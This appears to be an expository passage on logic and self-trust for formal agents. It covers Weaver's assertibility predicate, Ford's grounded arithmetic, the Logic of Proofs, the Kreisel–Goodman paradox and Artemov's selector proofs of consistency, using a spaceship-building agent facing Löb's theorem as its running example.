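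Weaver calls a sentence false if it implies ⊥, and weakly false if it implies J⊥. By capture, every false sentence is weakly false. Line 1 shows that L is weakly false, and line 2 shows that ¬L is false. These results are compatible, but they would conflict if weak falsity implied falsity, because line 1 would then yield ¬L, which line 2 refutes.

If the release implication for ⊥, J⊥ → ⊥, holds, then weak falsity implies falsity. So this implication leads to a contradiction, which proves its negation, ¬(J⊥ → ⊥). This is the same sentence as ¬¬J⊥.

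Excluded middle would be just as damaging. If L holds, line 1 gives J⊥. If ¬L holds, line 2 gives a contradiction, and capture again gives J⊥. With L ∨ ¬L we could therefore prove J⊥, and then ⊥ by the release rule. Intuitionistic logic does not let us infer J⊥ from ¬¬J⊥, so the proof stops at ¬¬J⊥. Avoiding the contradiction therefore depends on restricting both release and excluded middle.

¬¬J⊥ is still an awkward theorem. Weaver (2025) suggests reading it as "we cannot rule out the possibility that ⊥ is assertible". The theorem is stronger, since it shows that ruling this out would be contradictory. In intuitionistic logic ⊥ also implies any sentence B, so J⊥ implies JB, and ¬¬JB is provable for every B. A consistent theory with these laws can therefore never prove that a particular sentence is not assertible.

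### Assertibility as a licence to act

In the 2013 paper on rational agency, Weaver adds an assertibility predicate J to arithmetic. J applies to codes of sentences, including sentences that contain J. Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA. The axioms of the enlarged theory, written T_J here, are those of T, induction for the new formulas, the laws for J, and a "jump" axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. This version omits the release rule.

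T_J proves a single sentence that covers all its own proofs:

Every theorem of T_J is assertible.

The proof works inside T_J and shows that each line of a derivation is assertible. The jump axiom makes every axiom except itself assertible, and capture makes the jump axiom assertible. If a line B follows from A and A → B by modus ponens, and both are assertible, then the second law makes B assertible too. So T_J proves □A → JA for every A, where □ now means provability in T_J itself. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because T_J does not go on to infer A from JA.

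Weaver then changes the agent's licence by adding a "box rule", under which whenever a sentence A licenses an action, JA does too. The spaceship agent knows only that a proof of safety exists. It has proved □A, so it infers JA, which now licenses it to build the ship.

The variant with the Riemann hypothesis takes a few more steps. The hypothesis can be stated in arithmetic, so excluded middle applies to it, and the agent can still prove A ∨ □A. It continues as follows:

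1. A ∨ JA. From A ∨ □A, since □A → JA.
2. JA ∨ JA. From line 1 by capture.
3. JA. From line 2.

So the agent may build the ship without finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. For a plan with infinitely many steps, the agent similarly infers ∀n JA(n) from ∀n □A(n), and then J∀n A(n) by the last law. T_J also proves J Con(T_J) in this way, although by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove Con(T_J).

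An agent that acts on n-provability solves the same examples, but it trusts only proofs in the original theory T. Weaver's agent can also accept a proof from an assistant that reasons in T_J and uses J.

Deleting every □ would let the agent treat □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1) like Con(PA) → 0 = 1, but the box rule does not. Weaver points out that T_J proves □A → JA but not the converse, and that the laws do not let one infer J(A → B) from JA → JB.

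He also proves that if the axioms of T are true and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T_J proves neither A nor JA, nor JJA, and so on. The proof classifies sentences as rejected or unrejected in stages. All false arithmetical sentences are rejected at the first stage. JA is rejected one stage after A. An implication is rejected if there is a stage at which its conclusion is rejected and its premise is not. Capture, A → JA, is therefore never rejected, because its conclusion is always rejected later than its premise. J⊥ → ⊥, by contrast, is rejected at the first stage. Weaver verifies that no axiom of T_J is ever rejected and that modus ponens never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one.

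The guarantee requires T to be true, not just consistent. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), then T_J proves J(0 = 1), hence JA for every A, and the box rule permits every action. The same happens with a true T if the agent can use excluded middle for sentences that contain J, since T_J then proves J⊥. A designer who adopts the box rule must therefore prevent the agent from reasoning classically about assertibility.

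### Does the licence do all the work?

Weaver's agent builds the ship without concluding that the ship is safe. An obvious objection is that the agent can build it only because of the new licence. The agent still cannot infer A from □A, which was the original problem.

Weaver answers that extending the agent's theory cannot remove this inability. By Löb's theorem, no consistent extension could infer A from provability in that extension for every A, so a solution has to change what the agent may act on. The simplest change is to accept □A in place of A, but this fails for A ∨ □A and for ∀n □A(n). Assertibility gives the designer a principled way to let the agent act on more, because its laws determine which combinations of "true" and "provable" are good enough. Weaver adds that an agent expresses trust in A by proving JA or JJA, just as it does by proving A.

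This is a good reply to the charge that the new predicate is idle, but it leaves open where the trust comes from. For arithmetical sentences, the laws give an exact answer. Suppose JA holds. By excluded middle, either A is true or ¬A is. If ¬A is true, then J¬A by capture, and J¬A and JA together give J⊥. In the other direction, A implies JA by capture, and J⊥ implies JA. So T_J proves

JA ↔ (A ∨ J⊥).

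When the agent acts on JA, it acts on the claim that the ship is safe or a contradiction is assertible. Under the box rule, it disregards the second possibility. The agent cannot prove that this is justified, and it even proves ¬¬J⊥. The designer can justify the rule with Weaver's guarantee, but only by supplying the extra trust that T is true.

A forum post, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, suggests a defence. It argues that any agent must believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, or it could not confidently apply anything it proves. If so, the strict licence ("build the ship once you have proved A") already depends on trust that the theory does not supply, and the box rule requires more trust of the same kind. How much more depends on the theory. If one bad step would refute the claim, the strict licence needs only a consistent theory, but the box rule needs a theory that does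 not prove J⊥.

The difference between A and JA also matters when the agent plans. If it has proved JA and A → C, it can infer JC and act on C. But it cannot use JA to rule out the opposite of A. Suppose the sentence "the ship will blow up" licenses the agent to scrap the ship. An agent that has proved JA might want to prove that this sentence is not assertible, so that it can rely on the ship staying intact. T_J never proves this, because it proves ¬¬JB for every B.

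Restoring the release rule would let the agent conclude A, but would require distinguishing the agent's theory from its assistant's. Suppose the agent uses T_J plus the rule, and its assistant uses T_J alone. If the assistant reports a proof of A, the agent infers JA and then A. The agent can also infer Con(T_J) from J Con(T_J), so its theory is stronger than the assistant's. If the assistant uses the rule as well, Weaver notes that each use adds a J, so a proof of A with k uses establishes only A with k + 1 J's in front. The agent can remove the J's one by one if it knows k, but not if it knows only that some proof exists, with no limit on k. Feferman's finite batches of axioms had the same effect, in that the agent could conclude A if it knew in advance how much the proof would use.

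The box rule covers an assistant that reports theorems, but not a successor that acts on its own. To handle this harder case, Weaver constructs an infinite chain of agents with a non-standard notion of assertibility, but he leaves the problem partly open.

### Adding truth to assertibility

T_J has no truth predicate, and Tarski's theorem suggests that it could not have a classical one that applies to its own sentences. Weaver's system ATM, published in October 2025, combines assertibility with truth and meaningfulness. If a sentence A is meaningful, ATM proves that "A ↔ A is true" is assertible. If A is not meaningful, ATM proves that "A is not true" is assertible. A sentence is grounded if it does not refer to truth in a circle, and under ATM's axioms all grounded sentences are meaningful.

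Two sentences test the system: C, which is "C is not true", and D, which is "D is not assertible". ATM proves that if C is meaningful then ⊥ is assertible, and that if D is assertible then ⊥ is too. It also proves that it is not the case that C is not meaningful, and not the case that D is not assertible. ⊥ would be assertible if C were definitely either meaningful or not meaningful, or if D were definitely either assertible or not assertible. ATM avoids this by leaving both questions undecided. Weaver writes that this is "not a happy conclusion", though not a contradiction.

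He proves that ATM is consistent, again using rejected sentences, and that whenever ATM proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is meaningful, assertible and true. This is weaker than it sounds for an agent, because ATM establishes the truth of its theorems one at a time, after proving them, much as D1 gives □A only once A has a proof. ATM has no quantifiers and no arithmetic, so it cannot express "every theorem of ATM is true" or describe a report that a proof exists. The 2013 theory can do both of these things for assertibility. ATM adds evidence that an agent could reason about truth and assertibility together, if someone extends the consistency proof to a system with arithmetic.

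### Ford's grounded arithmetic

Weaver's 2011 system allows a sentence φ equivalent to ¬Jφ, but not one equivalent to ¬φ, which would be inconsistent. The computer scientist Bryan Ford permits any recursive definition, including L ≡ ¬L, in *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (2024). He prevents contradictions by changing the logic, adding premises to some rules of inference. These premises are similar to the checks a programming language makes on a value's type while a program runs. *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) applies this dynamic typing to arithmetic.

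*Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford 2026) explains that in grounded arithmetic we may assert a statement only if a terminating computation backs it. To evaluate L, a program must first evaluate L and then reverse the answer, so it never finishes. *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL* (Srikanth and Ford 2026) verifies this in the proof checker Isabelle. The logic therefore proves neither L nor ¬L. Weaver's logic, by contrast, proves both ¬¬L and L → J⊥ for its own paradoxical sentence L.

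The two logics also give up different principles. In the logic of *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026), double negations cancel, as they do in classical logic, but the usual way of proving an implication fails. If we suppose A and derive B, we may conclude A → B only if A is grounded, meaning that its computation settles. Both lines of Weaver's argument about L begin by supposing a sentence and end with an implication, so an agent using Ford's logic would first have to show that the supposed sentence is grounded.

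This version, called RGA, also defines "for every n" by computation. The statement "for every n, A(n)" is true if RGA's own search for proofs finds a proof of A(n) with n left as a variable, and false if the search refutes A(n) for a particular number. Unlike Willard's weaker theories, RGA proves that addition and multiplication always give a result. Ford has machine-checked proofs that RGA is consistent and that it proves exactly the well-formed statements that are true in its own sense. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, which assumes classical logic. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) also defines a truth predicate for all of RGA within RGA. Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate for consistent classical theories that include arithmetic.

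An agent that reasons in RGA would still have trouble proving the soundness schema, □A → A. □A means that an unbounded search for a proof of A succeeds. To prove the implication by supposing □A, the agent would first have to show that this search has a definite outcome, and Ford notes that RGA cannot certify this for its own unbounded searches. A report that a proof has been found would settle one such search, but it would not give the agent a general implication to apply to proofs not yet found.

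RGA handles the other two spaceship cases worse than Weaver's box rule does. The Riemann variant assumes that the hypothesis is either true or false. Excluded middle fails in RGA for statements with quantifiers, so the agent could not prove A ∨ □A in this way unless it had already settled the hypothesis. For plans with infinitely many steps, Weaver's last law lets the agent infer that ∀n A(n) is assertible if every A(n) is. Ford proves that RGA does not allow such an inference in general, because for some A(n), RGA proves every instance separately although ∀n A(n) is neither true nor false. A controller might pass every check on every step, and "the controller never fails" could still have no truth value in the logic the agent uses to decide whether to launch.

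## Having a proof and knowing that one exists

Weaver and Ford change the rules of logic or the meaning of "provable". An agent needs neither change if it reasons only about particular proofs. For every particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A", so an agent that receives a proof can use it. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle only when a variable replaces the particular number.

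### Explicit soundness

Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, gives a short two-case argument for explicit soundness, p : A → A.

- Suppose p codes a proof of A. Then T proves A, and since anything implies a theorem, T proves p : A → A.
- Suppose p does not code a proof of A. Then the proof checker rejects p, so T proves ¬(p : A). A refutable hypothesis implies anything, so T again proves p : A → A.

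The argument does not require T's theorems to be true. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a falsehood, yet it also proves explicit soundness for its own proofs. So explicit soundness means only that a theory can derive a conclusion given a specific proof of it, and is no evidence that the theory is reliable.

Explicit soundness also saves the agent no work. In the first case, the proof of p : A → A contains a proof of A. The spaceship agent might try to avoid writing out the proof by referring to it as "the output of my program", since it has already proved that this output codes a proof of A. T does prove that if the program's output codes a proof of A, then A. As Gadsby notes for computable functions in general, T can prove by calculation that the output is some number p, and the implication then follows from explicit soundness for p. But the calculation repeats the program's whole run and writes out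 p, so the agent still needs the proof itself, not just a description of it, to benefit from explicit soundness.

T can also carry out the argument by cases within itself. Take any p. If p : A, then A is provable, and so is p : A → A. If not, T can verify that the check fails, so p : A → A is provable in this case too. T therefore proves

∀p □(p : A → A).

But T does not, in general, prove ∀p (p : A → A). Since p does not occur in A, this sentence is equivalent to "if there is a p such that p : A, then A", which is □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if T proves A. When p is a variable, the argument by cases fails in the first case, because T can derive that A is provable but cannot, in general, derive A itself. In a non-standard model, p may be a phantom proof and A may be false.

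So T can prove every instance of a claim, and even prove that every instance is provable, without proving the claim itself. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, distinguishes proving every instance from proving that every instance is provable. Its example is the theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. PA proves each instance by a finite search, but this gives no reason to think that PA proves that it can prove them all. For explicit soundness, PA does prove that every instance is provable, but it still cannot prove the general claim.

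### The Logic of Proofs

Gödel's axioms of 1933 do not hold for □. As *What Are Justification Logics?* recounts, he made another proposal in 1938, in a lecture that appeared only after his death. He suggested replacing "A is provable" with "t is a proof of A". According to Nogina, Sergei Artemov carried out this idea in 1995 with the Logic of Proofs (LP). Its formulas contain terms for proofs, and it adds four axioms to classical propositional logic:

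- Application: s : (A → B) → (t : A → (s·t) : B).
- Checking: t : A → !t : (t : A).
- Sum: s : A → (s+t) : A, and likewise t : A → (s+t) : A.
- Explicit soundness: t : A → A.

The term s·t stands for the proof that joins s and t and then applies modus ponens. The term !t stands for a proof that t passes the check. The sum s+t joins the two texts, so it proves whatever either of them proves. This requires a text to count as a proof of each of its lines, not just the last. LP also has constants that stand for proofs of its axioms. With these, every theorem A of LP has a term p such that LP proves p : A.

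Application and checking are explicit versions of D2 and D3, and the last fact is an explicit version of D1. LP combines all three with soundness, a combination that Montague's theorem rules out for a single predicate. To see why no contradiction follows, choose a number p and let G be equivalent to "p does not code a proof of G". If p coded a proof of G, then G would follow by explicit soundness, so p would not code a proof of G. The assumption contradicts itself, so p does not code a proof of G, and T therefore proves G. But this proof has a different code number q, and q : G does not contradict G because G is only about p.

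Artemov's realization theorem lets us turn any theorem of S4, the logic of Gödel's 1933 axioms, into a theorem of LP by replacing each box with a suitable proof term. For example, □A → □□A becomes x : A → !x : (x : A). The troublesome formula □(□⊥ → ⊥) becomes c : (x : ⊥ → ⊥), which means only that c proves that a particular x does not code a proof of a contradiction.

LP was the first of a family of justification logics, which treat reasons for belief much as LP treats proofs. In *Justification Logic*, Artemov, Fitting and Studer (2011) show what the terms add with an example from the philosophy of knowledge. You drive through a region full of fake barns, none of them red, and see a red barn. Your impression of a barn is a poor reason to believe it is one, but your impression of a red barn is a good reason. If a box means "you know that", you seem to know that there is a red barn without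 knowing that there is a barn. With terms, "there is a barn" has a poor justification u and a good one a·v, where v is your reason for believing in a red barn and a is a proof that red barns are barns. A formal agent could likewise use terms to distinguish two derivations of a theorem if it trusts the axioms of only one.

But LP has no formula for "a proof of A exists", so it cannot express what the assistant in Weaver's story reports.

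### Explicit proofs together with Gödel's predicate

Nogina combines the two notions in a logic called GLA, after Gödel, Löb and Artemov, which has both □A and t : A. Some principles need both to be stated correctly. An example is the idea that if something is not a proof or not provable, this fact is itself provable. With boxes alone this is ¬□A → □¬□A, and for A = ⊥ it would mean that if PA is consistent, then PA proves its consistency. With terms alone, some fixed t would have to prove ¬(p : A) for infinitely many sentences A, but a single proof proves only finitely many sentences. The mixed version, ¬(p : A) → □¬(p : A), is correct because T can repeat the check of whether p proves A and prove that it fails.

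GLA also has a principle for the spaceship agent, which holds a proof t of □A but no proof of A. The principle is t : □A → A, and Nogina derives it essentially as follows:

1. ¬□A → ¬(t : □A). This is explicit soundness for □A, turned around.
2. ¬(t : □A) → □¬(t : □A). T can repeat the failed check.
3. ¬□A → □(t : □A → A). From lines 1 and 2, since a refutable hypothesis implies anything.
4. □A → □(t : □A → A). If A is provable, so is any conditional that ends in A.
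5. □(t : □A → A). From lines 3 and 4.
6. t : □A → A. From line 5 by the reflection rule.

The reflection rule lets us infer B once we have derived □B. The rule is valid for PA because PA's theorems are true, so if PA proves □B, a proof of B exists. But this justification does not produce the proof. An agent that reasons strictly in PA can prove line 5 quickly, yet to reach line 6 it may have to search for the proof of A that it wanted to avoid.

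If a designer built the rule into the agent, the agent could infer A from its proof of □A and build the ship, without proving anything that PA does not already prove. This is a little better than a licence to act on □A, because the agent can also use A as a premise. But like that licence, the rule does not help when the agent has proved only A ∨ □A, because it applies only once the agent has proved □A. Both also depend on a proof existing whenever T proves that one exists.

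The order of the two operators matters. In □(p : A) → A, the agent has not checked p and knows only that T proves p passes the check. T does not prove every sentence of this form. When A is ⊥, T refutes p : ⊥, so □(p : ⊥) is equivalent to □⊥ and the sentence is equivalent to Con(T). Con(T) also implies the sentence for every other A. Suppose □(p : A) holds but A is false. By explicit soundness, p does not code a proof of A, and T can verify this. T would then prove both p : A and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

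In her paper on reflection principles, Nogina shows that reflection principles with more boxes require more trust. With k boxes in front of p : A, the principle is equivalent over PA to ¬□□...□⊥, also with k boxes. Adding it to PA gives T_k in Turing's sequence of theories, which is built by adding consistency sentences. The soundness schema for PA is stronger than all these principles. Nogina also proves that every reflection principle that mixes boxes and proof variables is equivalent to one of these principles or to the schema, and that which one depends only on the number of boxes before the first proof variable.

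In GLA, the outer boxes of Löb's principle, □(□A → A) → □A, can be replaced by explicit proof terms, but the inner box, which claims only that a proof exists, has to stay. For some term l(x), GLA proves x : (□A → A) → l(x) : A, so a proof of a soundness instance can be turned into a proof of A. The inner box can't be replaced because T proves u : ⊥ → ⊥ for every particular u. If Löb's principle held with that formula in place of □⊥ → ⊥, T would prove ⊥. Evan Goris showed that all the boxes in a theorem of GL can be replaced by GLA's terms exactly when it is also a theorem of S4.

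### Would constructive logic help?

The online discussion *AI reflection problem* considered a remedy of this kind after a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky. The original poster wanted a principle by which an AI could trust its own theorem prover, and proposed using actual proofs, with the principle "if t proves P, then P" for all t and P. A commenter replied that this implies "if some t proves P, then P", so Löb's theorem applies again. Another suggested a separate axiom for each t and P, then noted that such axioms are already provable and do not express confidence in a proposed change to the AI. The original AI could verify any single proof its modified version might find, but to approve the change it would need to trust all of them in advance.

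The proposer answered that the mere existence of a proof is uninteresting because a sentence can have a proof and never be proved. The other commenter wondered whether this meant switching to constructive logic, and suspected that Löb's theorem would still hold there. The proposer had not meant that, but the idea is worth addressing. If a constructive proof that something exists must supply an example, then a proof of □A should supply an actual proof p of A, and explicit soundness should then let the agent derive A.

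Löb's theorem also holds for Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has PA's axioms but uses intuitionistic logic. The diagonal lemma and D1 to D3 hold for HA, and the twelve lines of Löb's proof use only the ordinary rules for "if", never excluded middle. So HA proves □A → A only when it proves A. HA does not exclude phantom proofs either, because its theorems are all theorems of PA and so hold in every non-standard model of PA. Simmons and Toninho's *Constructive Provability Logic* (2012) also develops an intuitionistic logic of provability that keeps a rule like Löb's.

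HA is constructive, so whenever it proves that some number has a property, it proves this of a particular number. So if HA proves □A, there is a standard number p that codes a proof of A, and HA proves A. But this rule applies only when HA has proved □A, and it does not yield the implication □A → A, where □A is only a hypothesis.

HA cannot even prove that the rule works. If it could, the following argument could be carried out in HA. If □□⊥ holds, then by the rule n : ⊥ is provable for some number n. Either n codes a proof of ⊥, or HA proves that it does not and is therefore inconsistent. Either way, □⊥ holds. HA would therefore prove □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove □⊥, which is false.

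PA also has the same rule for sentences of the form □A. If PA proves □A, then □A is true, and a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will find a proof. Changing the logic therefore gives the agent nothing new here. The search is guaranteed to end only because the existence claims of this kind that PA proves are true. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that a proof of a contradiction exists, but a search for one would never end.

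### The constructive meaning of "if" and "for all"

Intuitionists explain the logical words by describing what counts as a proof. Logicians call this the BHK interpretation, after Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, although the K at first stood for Georg Kreisel. Dean and Kurokawa (2016), in *Kreisel's Theory of Constructions, the Kreisel-Goodman Paradox, and the Second Clause*, give the clauses that matter here:

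- A proof of "there is an x such that A(x)" is an object c together with a proof of A(c).
- A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a construction that turns each c into a proof of A(c).
- A proof of A → B is a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

"Proof" in these clauses does not mean a derivation in a particular formal system. If derivations in HA counted as proofs, □A → A would appear to have an easy proof. A proof of □A supplies a number p that codes a derivation of A, and decoding p gives the derivation. This construction turns any proof of □A into a proof of A, even when HA cannot prove □A → A.

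Kreisel's second clause requires a proof of A → B to also include a proof that the construction works. For the decoding construction, this means proving that derivations in HA establish their conclusions, but HA cannot prove its own soundness. A formal agent needs this second proof too, because it acts on what it can prove about a construction.

Kreisel seems to have added the clause to meet two worries about the interpretation. The first is Gödel's complaint, in a 1933 lecture, that the interpretation refers to "any proof" although no procedure generates all constructive proofs. A proof of A may even go through A → B, so "any proof of A" can include proofs that contain the implication being explained. The second is that we should be able to recognise a proof when we see one, and nobody can inspect a construction's results for every possible proof of A. We can, however, check an accompanying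 proof that the construction works.

*Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* notes that the clause matters only for general methods, such as proofs of "if" and "for all" statements, because a proof of a "there is" statement is correct whenever its parts are. *A joint logic of problems and propositions* (2025) traces Kreisel's requirement back to Proclus, who applied it to geometric constructions. It also reports that Per Martin-Löf emphasised that the requirement fails in his constructive type theory.

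### Löb's theorem as a limit on interpreters

In type theory, the constructive reading is literal, because propositions are types and a proof of a proposition is a program of that type. A program of type A → B takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B. In their 2016 preprint *Löb's Theorem*, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein read □X as the type of source code for programs of type X. A program of type □X → X is then an interpreter, which takes source code and runs it.

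If a language has an interpreter for its own programs at every type, it has one of type □⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem, where it holds, turns this interpreter into a program of type ⊥, which would be a proof of a contradiction. So if Löb's theorem holds for a consistent language in which every program terminates, that language has no such interpreter. The blog post *lobs theorem is almost y combinator* (2016) shows that the proof of Löb's theorem nearly derives the Y combinator, a standard way to write programs that call themselves.

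Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein work in the proof assistant Agda. Their shortest version takes twelve lines and adds Löb's theorem to a tiny language as a basic construct. They then interpret the language in Agda, which shows that it is consistent if Agda is. The method extends to any language whose constructs can each be interpreted without knowing what other constructs exist, but it does not show that Löb's theorem holds for every language. The language Fω has a self-interpreter, which the preprint attributes to the lack of a separate syntax for types in the language's encoding.

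This form of the theorem shows that it is not enough for an agent to insist on receiving actual proofs. The input to an interpreter is a complete piece of source code, and an outside observer can run each closed program. But no single program in the language can do this for every input, just as T proves p : A → A for each p but does not prove the single statement that covers every p.

### The Kreisel–Goodman paradox

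Löb's theorem concerns proofs in a fixed theory or language. Kreisel and Nicolas Goodman wanted a theory of constructive proofs in general. Their theory of constructions, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, treats proofs as mathematical objects and includes statements such as "x proves A", which we should be able to decide for any given x and A. Goodman found that a naive version is inconsistent. Two of its principles are enough for a contradiction, once the language allows self-reference:

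- Reflection: if x proves A, then A. Here x is a variable for any proof whatever.
- Internalization: when the theory derives A, it can also derive "c proves A" for some particular c.

The contradiction comes from a sentence G equivalent to "no x proves G", by much the same steps as in Montague's theorem but with explicit proofs throughout. If some x proved G, then G would be true by reflection, and so no x would prove it. Therefore no x proves G, which is equivalent to G. Since G has now been derived, internalization gives some c that proves G, which contradicts the conclusion that no x does.

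Some commentators blamed Kreisel's second clause for the paradox. Dean and Kurokawa disagree and trace the contradiction to the interaction between reflection and internalization, two principles similar to ones in the Logic of Proofs. The argument supports them, since it never uses the second clause.

LP can have both principles because its proofs are proofs in PA and it has no quantifier over them. Its variable x stands for one unspecified number at a time. If we carry out the argument in PA, G becomes Gödel's sentence. For each particular p, PA can prove that p does not code a proof of G, but it cannot take the paradox's next step, which generalises this to all proofs. The paradox therefore needs only reflection for an arbitrary proof and the right to count the resulting argument as another proof, without phantom proofs or a fixed theory.

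Goodman's official theory blocks this by arranging constructions in levels. According to *Predicativity and parametric polymorphism of Brouwerian implication* (2017), he identified the levels with "maximal grasped domains", totalities of constructions that the mathematician has fully understood. The natural numbers are a grasped domain but not a maximal one, because understanding them already involves constructive functions on numbers. If a proof about a whole level belongs to a higher level, the proof of G is not among the proofs that G rules out. An agent using such a theory could endorse all the proofs its assistant might find at one level, but only by reasoning at a higher level.

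## Procedures that produce a proof for every case

Kreisel's pair consists of a construction that produces a proof of A(x) for each x, and a proof that the construction works. The pair also makes sense in PA, with formal derivations as the proofs, and it can exist even when PA does not prove ∀x A(x). Artemov, who devised the Logic of Proofs, has argued since 2019 that PA proves its own consistency in this way, although it does not prove the sentence Con(PA). If he is right, a formal agent may have a kind of self-trust that Gödel's and Löb's theorems seemed to rule out.

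### Selector proofs

Take an infinite series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, which a program can list. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a selector proof of the series in a theory T as a pair:

- a selector s, which is a computable procedure that takes a number n and outputs the code of a proof of F(n) in T;
- a verifier, which is a single proof in T of ∀x (s(x) : F(x)), the statement that the selector succeeds for every x.

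Both parts of a selector proof are finite, and a program can check whether a given pair is one. Artemov allows only primitive recursive selectors, which are programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Gadsby allows any program that the base theory can prove halts on every input.

Textbooks use such proofs without naming them. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of x whenever it holds of every smaller number, then it holds of every number. PA cannot quantify over formulas, so it expresses this principle with a separate sentence for each formula P. To prove the sentence for P, we apply ordinary induction to the formula "P holds of every number below x". This recipe is a selector, and PA can prove that it always yields a correct proof. Artemov argues that anyone who refuses to count selector proofs must also deny that PA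 proves complete induction. This is a fair point about complete induction, but consistency is different because PA has a single sentence that is at least a candidate for expressing it.

A selector proof requires more than T proving each F(n), since T may be unable to prove that it does. For example, we can argue that every line of a PA derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is false, so no number n codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. PA can then confirm this for each n by calculation. The argument is correct, but PA cannot carry it out because it cannot define truth for all its sentences.

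Given a selector proof, T proves each F(n), and this requires no assumption about T. The verifier yields s(n) : F(n), T can calculate the number s(n), and explicit soundness then yields F(n). If the verifier established only ∀x □F(x), T would prove only □F(n), and F(n) would follow only if T's theorems about which proofs exist are true. Gadsby notes that when the base theory's theorems about which proofs exist are true, a search for a proof of F(x) can itself serve as the selector.

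### The consistency proof

T_ω is the theory that combines all the finite stages of Turing's sequence of added consistency sentences. In 2021 Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what is wrong with the following argument as a proof, in T_ω, that T_ω is consistent. Let d be a derivation in T_ω. It uses finitely many axioms, so they all belong to some finite stage T_n. Con(T_n) is an axiom of T_ω, and it implies that d does not end in a contradiction.

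Artemov finds nothing wrong with the argument. It is a selector proof of the series "d does not code a proof of ⊥ in T_ω", one sentence for each d. By Gödel's second theorem, T_ω does not prove Con(T_ω), but the argument does not yield a proof of that sentence, because it uses different axioms for different derivations.

PA has no consistency sentences among its axioms, but it can use partial definitions of truth instead. The proof first appeared in *The Provability of Consistency*, and Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives a recent version. Given a derivation d in PA, the selector constructs a PA proof as follows:

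1. Read through d and find a number n such that every formula in it has complexity at most Σ_n.
2. Write down the formula Tr_n, which defines truth for formulas up to that complexity.
3. Prove that Tr_n holds of every axiom in d, and that the rules of inference never lead from formulas that satisfy Tr_n to one that does not.
4. Conclude, by induction on the lines of d, that every line satisfies Tr_n.
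5. Prove that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_n.
6. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of d, and so not its last line.

These steps are mechanical, and PA can prove that they always result in a valid proof. If s is the selector, PA therefore proves

∀x (s(x) : ¬(x : ⊥)).

In words, for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof that x does not code a proof of a contradiction. Con(PA) is a different sentence, ∀x ¬(x : ⊥). To derive Con(PA) from the first sentence, PA would need to prove, for a variable x, that the conclusion of s(x) is true, but explicit soundness covers only particular numbers. In a model with a phantom proof c of a contradiction, s(c) satisfies the formula for coding a proof that c does not code a proof of a contradiction, but s(c) is also a phantom, and its conclusion is false in the model. Gödel's theorem and Artemov's therefore do not conflict.

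The proof caused confusion when Artemov circulated it on a logicians' mailing list. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that PA cannot carry out the argument because it has no formula Tr_n in which n is a variable. PA does lack such a formula, but for a variable n it can still refer to the code of Tr_n and to the codes of proofs that contain Tr_n, which is all the verifier needs. Within days Heck agreed that PA proves ∀x □¬(x : ⊥) and questioned instead whether this statement means very much.

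### Is Con(PA) stronger than consistency?

Most logicians would say that PA has proved something about its consistency but not that it is consistent. Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that PA has proved it is consistent, and that the sentence Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent.

1. PA is consistent if no derivation in PA ends with 0 = 1.
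2. Derivations are finite texts, so standard numbers code all of them.
3. Consistency is therefore the claim that ¬(n : ⊥) holds for each standard number n.
4. No formula of PA picks out the standard numbers, so no sentence of PA has a quantifier that is restricted to them. In a non-standard model, the quantifier in Con(PA) also ranges over the non-standard elements.
5. The infinite list ¬(0 : ⊥), ¬(1 : ⊥), ¬(2 : ⊥), ... concerns only standard numbers, so it represents consistency faithfully.
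6. Con(PA) implies every sentence on the list, but the list does not imply Con(PA) over PA, because PA proves every sentence on the list and does not prove Con(PA).
7. The unprovability of Con(PA) therefore does not show that PA cannot prove its consistency.

Artemov calls the opposite inference a "strengthening fallacy". *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* approvingly describes his conclusion as a partial vindication of David Hilbert's programme of proving mathematics consistent by elementary means. Hilbert described a consistency proof as an operation on derivations together with a proof that the operation always succeeds.

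Nobody disputes lines 1, 2 and 6. Line 4 is right about models, but it is less clear that models determine what Con(PA) means. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objected that Con(PA) is a formal string, which is not by itself about non-standard codes. Artemov (2019), in *Forward*, answered that a formal string has an exact semantics, which we have to take into account. But we usually interpret sentences of arithmetic in the ordinary numbers, and there, as Artemov grants, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Non-standard models explain why PA does not prove the sentence. If they also changed its meaning, they would change the meaning of every universal sentence, including the commutative law x + y = y + x. Artemov partly accepts this consequence. He regards a proof of ∀x F(x) as a convenient way to establish the whole series, but does not accept its unprovability as evidence that PA cannot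 establish the series.

Artemov's own paper exposes a weakness in line 5. Each sentence on the list is about a single number, while consistency is the claim that all of the sentences are true. To show that PA can verify the equivalence of consistency and the list, Artemov has to write "every sentence on the list is true" as a single sentence of arithmetic, using a partial definition of truth. PA then proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). So although the list itself is weaker than Con(PA), stating in PA that everything on it is true is as strong as stating Con(PA).

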